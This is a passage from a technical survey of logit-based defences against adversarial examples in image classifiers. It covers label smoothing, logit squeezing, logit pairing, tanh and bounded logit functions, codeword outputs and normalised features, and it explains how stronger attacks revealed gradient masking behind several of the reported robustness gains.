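In adversarial logit pairing, x′ is an adversarial version of x. In clean logit pairing, x and x′ are two random, unaltered training images, usually from different classes.

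Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced both kinds of pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They included the clean kind as a control, to see how much of the benefit came from pairing alone, and were surprised when it seemed to make networks robust. They guessed that small logits were responsible, because two images of different classes can have similar logits only if their logit gaps are small, and they tried logit squeezing to test this. Adversarial pairing does not limit the logits in the same way, because its penalty is zero whenever an image and its adversarial version have the same logits, however large.

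### Why the best gap becomes finite

With smoothed targets, cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is e raised to the gap between their logits, so the best gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the targets. With ten classes and 0.1 of the target spread over the wrong ones, it is

ln(0.9 / (0.1/9)) = ln 81 ≈ 4.4

The second version of label smoothing gives a logit gap of ln 91, or about 4.5. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves the general result for networks trained to match another network's probabilities. It also proves that the loss in adversarial training with ordinary labels has no minimum at any finite logits, so widening the gap can still lower the loss even when training includes attacks.

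*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the logits of networks trained with different amounts of smoothing. Without smoothing, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15. With targets of 0.91 and 0.01, they ranged from −0.55 to 4.5, and with targets of 0.19 and 0.09, they ranged from −0.08 to 0.7. These last two ranges are about 5.1 and 0.8 wide, close to the predicted gaps of 4.5 and 0.75.

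Logit squeezing also makes the best logits finite, because the penalty rises at a constant rate as the logits grow, while cross-entropy falls more and more slowly. For a single image with ten classes and β = 0.1, the best gap is about 4.5, almost the same as with label smoothing. If β is above about 0.95, the best logits are all zero, so training no longer favours correct predictions. Shafahi and colleagues applied the penalty to whole batches, which puts their values of β on a different scale. Large values still often made training fail, and one MNIST network with β = 10 had a test accuracy of 12.93%.

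*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) identifies this finite optimum for each example as the main difference from plain cross-entropy. The finite optimum does not guarantee robustness, because training can reach a gap of 4.4 just by scaling down the last layer.

### The reported gains

Kannan and colleagues tested adversarial pairing on ImageNet with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual one. Earlier defences had at most 1.5% accuracy under their attacks. Their own adversarial training, which mixed clean and attacked images and took about six days on 50 graphics processors, reached 3.9%, and adding the pairing penalty raised this to 27.9%. All the attacks were targeted, because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of dog for a similar one, which is not a very meaningful error. No attack took more than ten steps.

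Shafahi and colleagues reported that label smoothing and logit squeezing could match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when combined with Gaussian noise added to the training images. The table gives results for a budget of 8/255. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in pixel levels.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy | 20 steps of PGD on logit differences |
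|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, noise of 20 | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Label smoothing, noise of 30 | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

The squeezed network beat the adversarially trained one under both attacks. The smoothed network beat it only under the cross-entropy attack, and lost 13 points when the attack used logit differences. On CIFAR-100, a squeezed network had 26.00% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, compared with 16.50% for adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training did better, with 93.20% compared with 83.60% for the best alternative.

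### Why the penalties needed noise

Without noise, neither penalty protected the MNIST networks at all. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. For the black-box column, Shafahi and colleagues generated the adversarial examples using an ordinary network.

| MNIST training | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 99.36% | 0.00% | 29.33% |
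| Logit squeezing | 64.14% | 0.00% | 24.52% |
| Noise | 99.09% | 11.24% | 89.44% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 99.20% | 76.81% | 89.50% |
| Logit squeezing and noise | 99.21% | 79.13% | 89.47% |

Label smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap, but it shrank the logit gap at least as much, so the estimated smallest perturbation needed to flip the prediction fell slightly. With noise, the gradient gap shrank much more. Label smoothing then made the gradients smaller and better aligned, while squeezing made them smaller and widened the logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that the penalties act only at the training images, and that noise extends their effect to the surrounding points where adversarial examples lie.

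A calculation with two classes shows why noise and a finite best gap could work together. Suppose an ordinary network has a gap of 10 and noise typically moves it by 2, a fifth of its size. The average loss rises by about 0.0003, because cross-entropy is nearly flat at large gaps. With smoothed targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the best gap is 2.2, and noise that moves it by a fifth raises the average loss by about 0.009, roughly thirty times as much. Smoothed targets therefore put more pressure on training to reduce the gap's slope around the training images, which makes the gap less sensitive to noise.

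The penalties seem to have added less robustness than the white-box results alone would suggest. Adding either penalty to the noise raised white-box accuracy by more than 65 points but black-box accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Adversarial training reached 96.81% on the same black-box test, so there was room for improvement. Gradient masking would produce an increase that appears only under white-box gradient attacks.

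### Better step sizes and more starting points

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained networks with these penalties, including the noise, and searched for the settings that made PGD strongest. On MNIST, the standard attack took 40 steps of 0.01, the stronger one took 200 steps of about 0.2, and the strongest repeated this from 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, the standard attack took 10 steps of two pixel levels, the stronger one took 400 steps of four, and the strongest repeated this from 100 starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

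| Network | Standard PGD | Larger and more steps | Many starting points as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

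The squeezed MNIST network had the same penalty strength and noise level as one that Shafahi and colleagues measured at 72.44%, so that figure was probably also far too high. The CIFAR-10 comparison is less direct, because Mosbach and colleagues used a smaller network, different settings and twice the budget.

They traced the difference to the shape of the loss around each image, which had many local maxima where PGD could stop. For some MNIST images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a loss above ln 10, which guarantees a misclassification. Mądry and colleagues had found that the final losses on their own networks clustered tightly, but the losses here did not, so PGD from a few starting points was a poor test.

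Shafahi and colleagues had themselves checked for gradient masking. On one squeezed CIFAR-10 network, attacking from nine starting points lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%. An attack with 1,000 steps and a loss based on logit differences lowered it from 49.73% to 40.94%. They acknowledged that the network was less robust than an adversarially trained one under this longer attack, but concluded that its gradients were not masked. They reported the effects of restarts and extra steps separately, whereas Mosbach and colleagues combined them with larger steps.

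### Attacks without gradients

Some gradient-free attacks also failed on the penalised networks. Mosbach and colleagues tested SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing a network's outputs at random nearby points. Under this attack, the squeezed MNIST network kept 54.1% accuracy and the clean-paired one kept 44.8%. An attack that follows an estimated gradient can get stuck at the same local maxima as one that follows the exact gradient.

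Square Attack, the random-search method in AutoAttack, avoids this problem by changing square patches of the image and keeping the changes that help the attack. *Square Attack* (2019) reports results on the networks that Mosbach and colleagues had released. A single run of up to 20,000 queries reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 2.6% on MNIST and 7.2% on CIFAR-10. Two other black-box attacks were less effective on the MNIST network, with Bandits reducing its accuracy to 37.3% and SignHunter to 65.7%. Adversarial examples therefore existed for nearly every image, and the networks resisted some attacks because those attacks failed to find them.

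### Label smoothing without noise

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing can defeat ordinary PGD even without noise. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert (2019) found that smoothing generally improved robustness on several datasets, including against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Fu and colleagues then trained a large CIFAR-10 network with targets of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each of the others, and attacked it in more ways, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

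| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of half the size | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 specially chosen starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The smoothed network's accuracy rose by almost 11 points when the attack took twice as many steps of half the size, a change that should not make an attack much weaker. Fu and colleagues suggested that large steps help the attack escape a bad direction. Replacing cross-entropy with logit differences hardly changed the accuracy, which was then 74.10%. The most effective change was to start the attack from points chosen to produce varied logits.

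The attack in the last row of the table needs no access to the smoothed network's gradients, yet it removes nearly all of the apparent robustness. The result of such a transfer attack can depend heavily on the choice of substitute network, or surrogate. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that attacks using ordinary surrogates fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 more often than attacks using robust surrogates, by an average of 35 percentage points. Robust surrogates worked better against a highly robust network, where one attack's success rate was 8.16% with a robust surrogate and 0.53% with an ordinary one.

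This weakens another result in favour of the penalties. Shafahi and colleagues reported that penalised networks reached up to about 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterative black-box attacks, compared with 64% for adversarial training. However, they used an adversarially trained network as the surrogate, the network on which the adversarial examples are made. If the penalised networks still relied on the same fragile patterns as ordinary ones, an ordinary surrogate would have been a harder test. Choosing a surrogate by its robustness score would not solve the problem. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared ten defended CIFAR-10 models with very different scores under AutoAttack, and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred to other networks.

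The more recent *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) penalises the variance of each image's logits, both on the original image and on a masked copy. Under PGD with the DLR loss, the network came close to the 42.27% accuracy of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, and kept 87.64% on clean images. The DLR loss does not depend on logit scale, so scale alone cannot explain this result. But PGD may still have got stuck in local maxima, the problem that made restarts and Square Attack necessary for the earlier penalties. It therefore remains unclear whether the penalty makes the network robust.

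### Adversarial pairing on ImageNet

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reports attacks on an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps at the same budget of 16/255, targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks, which are easier for the attacker, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

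Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released network but said that their 27.9% came from other networks, which they had not released. The test therefore did not directly refute the original figure, but it did show that the method could produce a network with almost no robustness and that the ten-step limit in the original evaluation was far too low to detect this. Engstrom and colleagues found that attacks needed more steps on the paired network than on an ordinary one, but reduced both to roughly 0% accuracy.

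They also pointed out that the paired network's training differed from standard adversarial training in two ways. The classification loss used clean images, so adversarial examples affected training only through the pairing penalty. Those examples were targeted, so they were not chosen to raise the loss as much as possible.

### What pairing adds to adversarial training

Mosbach and colleagues tested adversarial pairing more widely and found that it kept some robustness. The table gives accuracy under their strongest PGD attack. "Mixed" training used half clean and half adversarial images, as Kannan and colleagues recommended. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the attacks were targeted.

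| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images and pairing | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Mixed and pairing | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial images only | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Adversarial images only, and pairing | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

Adding pairing to mixed training raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Adding it to training on adversarial images alone changed accuracy little or lowered it. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues were also unsure whether the remaining gains were real or came from a distorted loss surface that even their strongest attack could not fully search.

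Pairing is more directly linked to robustness than squeezing because it penalises the change that an attack makes to the logits. It can also lower clean accuracy, and did so by 4.2 points on Tiny ImageNet when all the training images were adversarial. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) found a similar drop and proposed matching the relative sizes of the logits instead of their exact values. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) aims to keep a network robust as engineers retrain it against new attacks, by penalising the largest change that an attack can cause in the logits.

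### Label smoothing within adversarial training

Label smoothing can also help a little when the training images are adversarial. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared uniform smoothing with a version that smooths the labels of difficult images more. They measured difficulty by how often the network misclassified an image during the first 90 passes through the data. The stronger attack they used, adaptive auto attack, adjusts its starting points as it runs.

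| Dataset and attack | Adversarial training | With uniform smoothing | With smoothing by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 56.44% | 57.20% | 58.43% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger attack | 51.80% | 51.99% | 54.03% |
| SVHN, PGD | 52.88% | 66.20% | 76.53% |
| SVHN, stronger attack | 35.20% | 38.44% | 42.01% |
| STL-10, stronger attack | 33.12% | 32.05% | 34.75% |

On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty raised accuracy by almost 24 points under PGD but by about 7 under the stronger attack, so most of the gain under PGD probably came from masking. The smaller gains under the stronger attack are more credible, and they appeared on all the datasets tested. Uniform smoothing had mixed effects.

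Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to less memorisation, an explanation that does not involve the size of the logits. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% for the 10,000 easiest. Ordinary training reached about 78% clean accuracy with either set. They concluded that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them, which harms robustness on new images. Removing the hardest tenth of the training images raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the stronger attack to 52.56%, which supports this explanation.

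The effect of smoothing also depends on the amount. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced gradient masking by combining heavy smoothing with single-step adversarial training, and cited evidence that moderate smoothing improves robustness. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, smoothed each true label by mixing it with another classifier's prediction. Giving that prediction a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 improved robustness, but high weights reduced it.

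Smoothed labels can also come from a teacher network or from averaging a network's own earlier predictions. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) says such labels improve adversarial training and reduce overfitting, but that researchers have no unified explanation for why. Small logit gaps probably don't fully explain the benefit, because a penalty with the opposite aim can also help. In *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024) rewarded larger differences between the correct class's probability and those of the other classes during adversarial training, and reported better accuracy under AutoAttack.

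## Capping logits with a bounded function

Penalties discourage large logits, but passing every score through a function with a limited range just before softmax rules them out. The usual choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises steadily from −1 to 1. The function's input is the pre-logit, and its output multiplied by a fixed positive scale γ is the logit. With tanh, every logit lies between −γ and γ.

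### An increasing cap changes no decision

Suppose an engineer adds tanh to a network that has already finished training. Tanh is strictly increasing, so for any two classes i and j

tanh(zᵢ) > tanh(zⱼ) exactly when zᵢ > zⱼ

The class with the largest pre-logit therefore also has the largest logit. This is true for every input, including perturbed ones, so the capped network assigns the same labels as before and has the same adversarial examples. In the earlier example, the scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for ship become 0.9993, 0.9640 and −0.7616, and cat still has the highest score. The proof works for any strictly increasing function applied to all classes alike.

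The cap changes the gradients. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 0.071 at z = 2 and 0.0013 at z = 4. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 when z is above about 9, so the computed slope is zero and a gradient-based attack can stall. An attacker can avoid this by removing the cap, attacking the pre-logits and using the resulting images against the full network.

Tanh also distorts the linear estimate of the smallest perturbation that flips the prediction. This estimate is the logit gap divided by the gradient gap. Suppose the cat score starts 2 above the dog score, both scores are exactly linear in the image, and a perturbation of size ε can lower the cat score by 250ε while raising the dog score by 250ε. The estimate is then 2/500, or 0.004, which is exactly where the scores meet. After tanh, the logit gap is 0.035 and the gradient gap is 18, so the estimate falls to about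 0.002, even though the prediction still flips at 0.004.

Such a cap can therefore make a network more robust only if it is in place during training and changes what the network learns. The bound alone does not guarantee a gentle slope. The function tanh(1000z) stays between −1 and 1, but its slope at zero is 1,000. Even with all logits between −1 and 1, the logit gap can fall from 2 to −2 when the image changes by a single pixel level.

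### Why the pre-logits still diverge under tanh

Kanai and colleagues proved in a 2020 paper that ordinary cross-entropy has no finite optimal logits. In Theorem 2 of the same paper, they considered training a network with a cap, using tanh or a sigmoid before softmax and a fixed, finite γ. Under the same assumptions, the optimal logits are finite, but every optimal pre-logit is infinite.

The proof uses the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to the pre-logit of class k is

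γ · (pₖ − tₖ) · g′(zₖ)

where g is the bounding function, pₖ is the probability of class k, and tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Bounded logits cannot give any class a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so the middle factor is never zero. With ten classes and γ = 1, for example, the best possible logits are 1 for the correct class and −1 for the rest, which gives the correct class a probability of only 0.45. The derivative can vanish only where the slope of tanh does, and tanh is flat only in the limit of infinitely large inputs. Training therefore keeps pushing the correct pre-logit up and the others down.

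The push on a pre-logit z weakens quickly as z grows, because the slope of tanh shrinks like 4e⁻²ᶻ. If gradient descent could adjust z directly, z would grow like half the logarithm of training time. The cap thus moves the unlimited growth from the logits to the pre-logits.

Kanai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images with logit squeezing, label smoothing or tanh, at eight settings each. They attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 4/255, half the usual limit. Robust accuracy was almost zero whenever the average length of the logit vector exceeded about seven. Networks with tanh were vulnerable even with small logits if their pre-logits were large, so Kanai and colleagues looked for a function that would keep both small.

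### A bounded function with a peak

They proposed the bounded logit function, or BLF:

g(z) = 2[zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²] − 1, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Like tanh, the function has a slope of 1 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative inputs. But it goes past these limits first. For positive inputs, it rises above 1, peaks and then falls back towards 1. For negative inputs, it falls below −1, reaches a minimum and then rises back towards −1.

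The peak is easier to find after a substitution. Let s = tanh(z/2). Then σ(z) = (1 + s)/2, and the formula simplifies to

g(z) = s + (z/2)(1 − s²)

The derivative of s is (1 − s²)/2, so the slope of the whole function is

g′(z) = (1 − s²)(1 − zs/2)

The first factor is positive for every finite z, so the slope is zero only where z · tanh(z/2) = 2. The solutions are about 2.40 and −2.40, since tanh(1.20) is about 0.834 and 2.40 × 0.834 is about 2. At these points s = 2/z, and putting this into the simplified formula gives

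g(z) = 2/z + (z/2)(1 − 4/z²) = z/2

The function therefore peaks at about 1.20 and has its lowest value at about −1.20.

Theorem 3 applies the same chain rule to this function. The slope now reaches zero at a finite pre-logit, so the loss has a finite optimum. The optimal pre-logit is 2.40 for the correct class and −2.40 for every other class, which gives logits of 1.20γ and −1.20γ. If the correct class's pre-logit overshoots 2.40, its logit falls, and training lowers the pre-logit back toward 2.40. In the trained networks, the largest pre-logit averaged about 2.4 for every γ, as predicted.

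The best logit gap is 2.40γ. At γ = 1.2, the largest scale Kanai and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, this gap gives a highest probability of 0.66, so even a perfectly fitted image gets only modest confidence.

This function is not increasing everywhere, so adding it to a trained network could change decisions. A class with a pre-logit of 10 would get a logit of 1.001 and rank below a class with a pre-logit of 2.40, whose logit is 1.20. Theorem 3 fixes the best values only at the training images. The pre-logits could still change steeply between those images, so the theorem does not imply robustness.

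### Results under weak and strong attacks

Kanai and colleagues tested the function on two small convolutional networks for MNIST, and on ResNet-18 and a WideResNet, which is wider and deeper, for CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate under 100 steps of ordinary PGD with the function than with label smoothing, logit squeezing or TRADES.

They then ran four other attacks. SPSA and Square Attack do not use exact gradients. The other two use AutoAttack's version of PGD, one on cross-entropy and the other on the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR), each with five starts. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255, first without the cap and then with it.

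| Network and training | SPSA | Square Attack | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 0.3% → 23.4% | 0.3% → 31.7% | 0.0% → 3.8% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| WideResNet, standard | 0.1% → 13.9% | 0.2% → 30.8% | 0.0% → 6.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.6% → 58.7% | 54.5% → 53.8% | 48.6% → 51.5% | 46.1% → 46.2% |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 60.6% → 62.3% | 59.7% → 60.9% | 53.1% → 55.9% | 51.6% → 51.0% |

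With standard training, the cap seems to protect almost a third of the images from Square Attack, but it protects none from the targeted attack. Kanai and colleagues trained networks with several values of γ and reported the best result for each attack, so 0.0% under the targeted attack means that every value they tried failed. They took the Square Attack results as evidence that the cap does more than hide gradients. But a random search can also miss adversarial examples, and the images that survived Square Attack had some that its 5,000 random queries did not find.

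With adversarial training, capping the logits raised accuracy by about three points under PGD on cross-entropy, but under the targeted attack it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points for ResNet-18 and lowered it by 0.6 for the WideResNet. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance. TRADES scored 49.9% and 53.8% under the same targeted attack, higher than the capped networks on both architectures.

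On MNIST, the cap kept some of its benefit. At a budget of 0.15, half the usual one, it raised the accuracy of the two standardly trained networks under the targeted attack from 44.2% to 57.0% and from 27.7% to 38.6%. Label smoothing did better on the first network, at 61.7%, and logit squeezing did slightly better on the second, at 39.8%, so the peaked function had no clear advantage over these penalties.

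Kanai and colleagues acknowledged that none of these methods is robust enough without adversarial training, but argued that they still help against practical threats, such as untargeted and black-box attacks. However, an attacker who wants any wrong label can target each wrong class in turn, and an attacker without access to the network can do the same on a substitute network. Kanai and colleagues reported no tests with adversarial examples made on another network.

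The tests also leave out the fast adaptive boundary attack and a combined score for one fixed network, both of which are part of the AutoAttack procedure. Because Kanai and colleagues chose γ separately for each attack, the figures in one row of the table may belong to different networks. A single network's accuracy under all the attacks together could be lower than any figure in that row.

### Why untargeted attacks failed

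At the optimum in Theorem 3, all the wrong classes have the same logit, so an untargeted attack on cross-entropy has no clear direction to follow. A small γ makes this worse by keeping the probabilities close together even when the pre-logits differ. The targeted attack aims at one class at a time, which probably explains much of its success.

The peak can also send an attack in the wrong direction. If the correct pre-logit is 3, just past the peak, raising it to 4 lowers the logit slightly. An attacker following the gradient therefore raises the pre-logit, moving away from the decision boundary. Kanai and colleagues checked for this by replacing the function with tanh, running PGD on the modified network and testing the resulting images on the original. The replacement barely affected clean accuracy, which stayed at 94.58% with standard training and rose from 82.42% to 83.38% with adversarial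 training.

Attacking through tanh worked better only on the network with standard training, and only at budgets above 10/255. Kanai and colleagues concluded that misleading gradients beyond the peak did not account for all of the measured robustness. The check supports that narrow conclusion but does not rule out other attack failures, because the modified attack still used untargeted cross-entropy. An attack on the pre-logits themselves, aimed at one wrong class at a time, would have been a more thorough test.

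### Smaller layer norms without more robustness

The cap changed what the networks learned, lowering the average magnification factor of ResNet-18's convolutional layers from 19.6 to 11.2 with standard training and from 17.1 to 4.4 with adversarial training. The average for TRADES was 13.3. Kanai and colleagues suggested that these smaller factors, which help bound the Lipschitz constant, explain the improvement in robustness.

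The targeted attack makes this explanation doubtful. Robust accuracy was almost the same with a layer factor about four times smaller, as one would expect if the logit gap shrank along with the slopes. The factors may also overstate how much the slopes fell. In standard ResNets, batch normalisation follows each convolution and rescales its outputs to a standard spread, which cancels changes in the overall size of the convolution's weights.

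Kanai and colleagues also measured how much random noise of up to 16/255 changed the loss on eight images. In adversarially trained models, the loss varied by an average of 0.269 without the cap and 0.0068 with it. Small logits alone can produce this result. At γ = 0.1, the smallest scale they tried, ten-class cross-entropy differs by at most 0.43 between the best and worst possible logits, no matter how easily the prediction flips.

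The effect disappeared when the scale γ was learned during training. The layer factors were 20.1 and 16.8, about the same as without a cap, and robustness did not improve even under PGD. By Theorem 3, the best pre-logits are still 2.40 and −2.40 for any finite γ, but a larger γ always lowers the loss on correctly classified images, so the best scale is infinite. Finite pre-logits are therefore not enough to improve robustness, and the apparent benefit depended on keeping the scale small.

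The exact shape of the function seems to matter less. A plain sine wave, which also has peaks at finite inputs, did about as well under PGD as the proposed function. A single wave that fades to zero on both sides did worse.

### Codeword outputs

A cap can change decisions if the network adds up several capped values to score each class. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, studied a design of this kind. Each class has a codeword, a string of +1s and −1s, and a separate binary classifier predicts each position. The score of class m is

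hₘ = Σ aₘⱼ · tanh(zⱼ), summed over the positions j

where aₘⱼ is position j of the codeword and zⱼ is the output of classifier j. Suppose one class has the codeword (+1, +1, +1), another has (−1, −1, −1), and the classifiers output 1, 1 and −5. Without tanh, the sum is −3 and the second class wins. With tanh, it is about 0.52 and the first class wins, because no single classifier can outvote the other two.

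Longer codewords can tolerate more errors. If any two codewords of 16 positions differ in at least eight places, the nearest codeword is still the correct one when any three classifiers are wrong. An attacker must therefore fool at least four at once. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) gives two more reasons to expect robustness: the decoder reserves a sizeable region of the output space for uncertain predictions, and separately trained classifiers make less correlated errors.

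Verma and Swami proposed codewords as a defence in 2019. According to *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020), they reported that the untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 29% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 100% for an ordinary network. Their best network kept 57.4% accuracy against strong attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

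In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues cut this figure to less than 5% at the same budget. Philippon and Gagné explain that the network passed its outputs through tanh, then a logarithm, then softmax, which masked the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all three steps by computing their perturbations directly on the output of each binary classifier.

Philippon and Gagné suspected that the design had failed partly because its classifiers shared layers, so that one perturbation could fool many of them. They trained 16-position ensembles with different amounts of sharing and attacked them with 200 steps of PGD, using several losses, with and without tanh. The table gives the lowest accuracy under these attacks at 0.031.

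| CIFAR-10 ensemble | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks, probabilities added | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Codewords, layers shared by groups of four | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Codewords, layers shared by pairs | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Codewords, independent classifiers | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Codewords, independent, adversarial training | 80.7% | 41.6% |

All the codeword ensembles used the same tanh decoder, so the cap cannot explain the rise from 1.4% to 26.4%. The rise more likely came from having independent classifiers learn different tasks. Longer codewords can correct more errors, but they did not help further. Philippon and Gagné attributed this to greater overlap between the classifiers' tasks.

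They ruled out strong gradient masking because accuracy fell to about 0% when they raised the perturbation budget to 0.08. The attack therefore works at that budget, but the attack could still miss adversarial examples at 0.031. With adversarial training, the 16 networks together were less accurate on both clean and attacked images than the single, larger network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 87.3% and 45.8%, although the attacks were not identical.

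### Codewords trained with squared error

In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) gave each class a random codeword of 128 numbers between −1 and 1. They trained a single network with tanh outputs to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the correct codeword. The network predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its outputs. It reached 93.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about the same as an ordinary network.

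Saito and Roy adapted the gradient attacks to the squared-error loss and reported large gains in robustness. They also designed a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack for codewords and found that the codeword network still did better against it than an ordinary network. But their measurements contain clear signs of failed attacks. This table gives the codeword network's accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 pixel levels.

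| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 60.4% | 38.9% |
| 10 steps of 0.05 | 39.0% | 8.9% |
| 40 steps of PGD, 0.01 each | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 40-step attack did far worse than the single-step attack, though a working attack should do at least as well with more steps. On Fashion-MNIST, changing the step size and number of steps shifted the measured accuracy by 71 points. The standard Carlini–Wagner attack also left accuracy above 58% on CIFAR-10, although it should succeed on every image because it has no fixed budget.

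### Normalised features and weights

Another way to bound the logits is to remove the lengths of the vectors that produce them. The last layer normally computes the logit of class k as the inner product of a weight vector Wₖ and a feature vector v, plus a constant. Without the constant, the logit is

‖Wₖ‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θₖ

where θₖ is the angle between the two vectors. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, scaled both vectors to length 1, which leaves cos θₖ, a number between −1 and 1. During training they also subtracted a margin from the correct class's cosine, so the network had to separate the classes by a wider angle.

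If a trained network has no constants, scaling its features changes no decision, because it divides all the logits of an image by the same positive number. Scaling the weight vectors can change decisions, since their lengths differ between classes. Pang and colleagues expected the main benefit to come during adversarial training. A perturbation that only lengthens or shortens the feature vector v cannot flip a label, so normalising the features directs the attack toward changing the angles. Training also gains little from making v longer on easy images, so hard images get more weight.

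They added the method to standard adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, and attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.031. The feature attack works on the network's internal features instead of its logits. Each cell gives accuracy without normalisation, then with it.

| Training | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Feature attack | Fast adaptive boundary attack |
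|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 53.97% → 59.36% | 51.63% → 57.59% | 52.38% → 52.88% | 51.23% → 54.45% |
| Logit pairing | 52.29% → 57.69% | 50.13% → 51.78% | 49.55% → 48.64% | 50.54% → 51.86% |
| TRADES | 56.48% → 62.02% | 54.84% → 60.75% | 55.09% → 58.13% | 53.58% → 53.50% |

The gain was more than five points in every case under 20 steps of PGD. By the lowest figure for each network, standard adversarial training gained 1.7 points, while logit pairing lost 0.9 and TRADES lost 0.1. Normalised logits are close together, which weakens untargeted attacks on cross-entropy, so part of the gain under PGD may come from the weakened attack. The remaining improvement for standard adversarial training could be real, but it is much smaller than the gain under PGD.

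### Bounded hidden units

Designers can also cap the values inside the network. In *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) replaced the rectified linear unit with a bounded version, min(max(z, 0), t), which stops rising at t, and added Gaussian noise to the training images. They wanted to stop small changes from growing from layer to layer.

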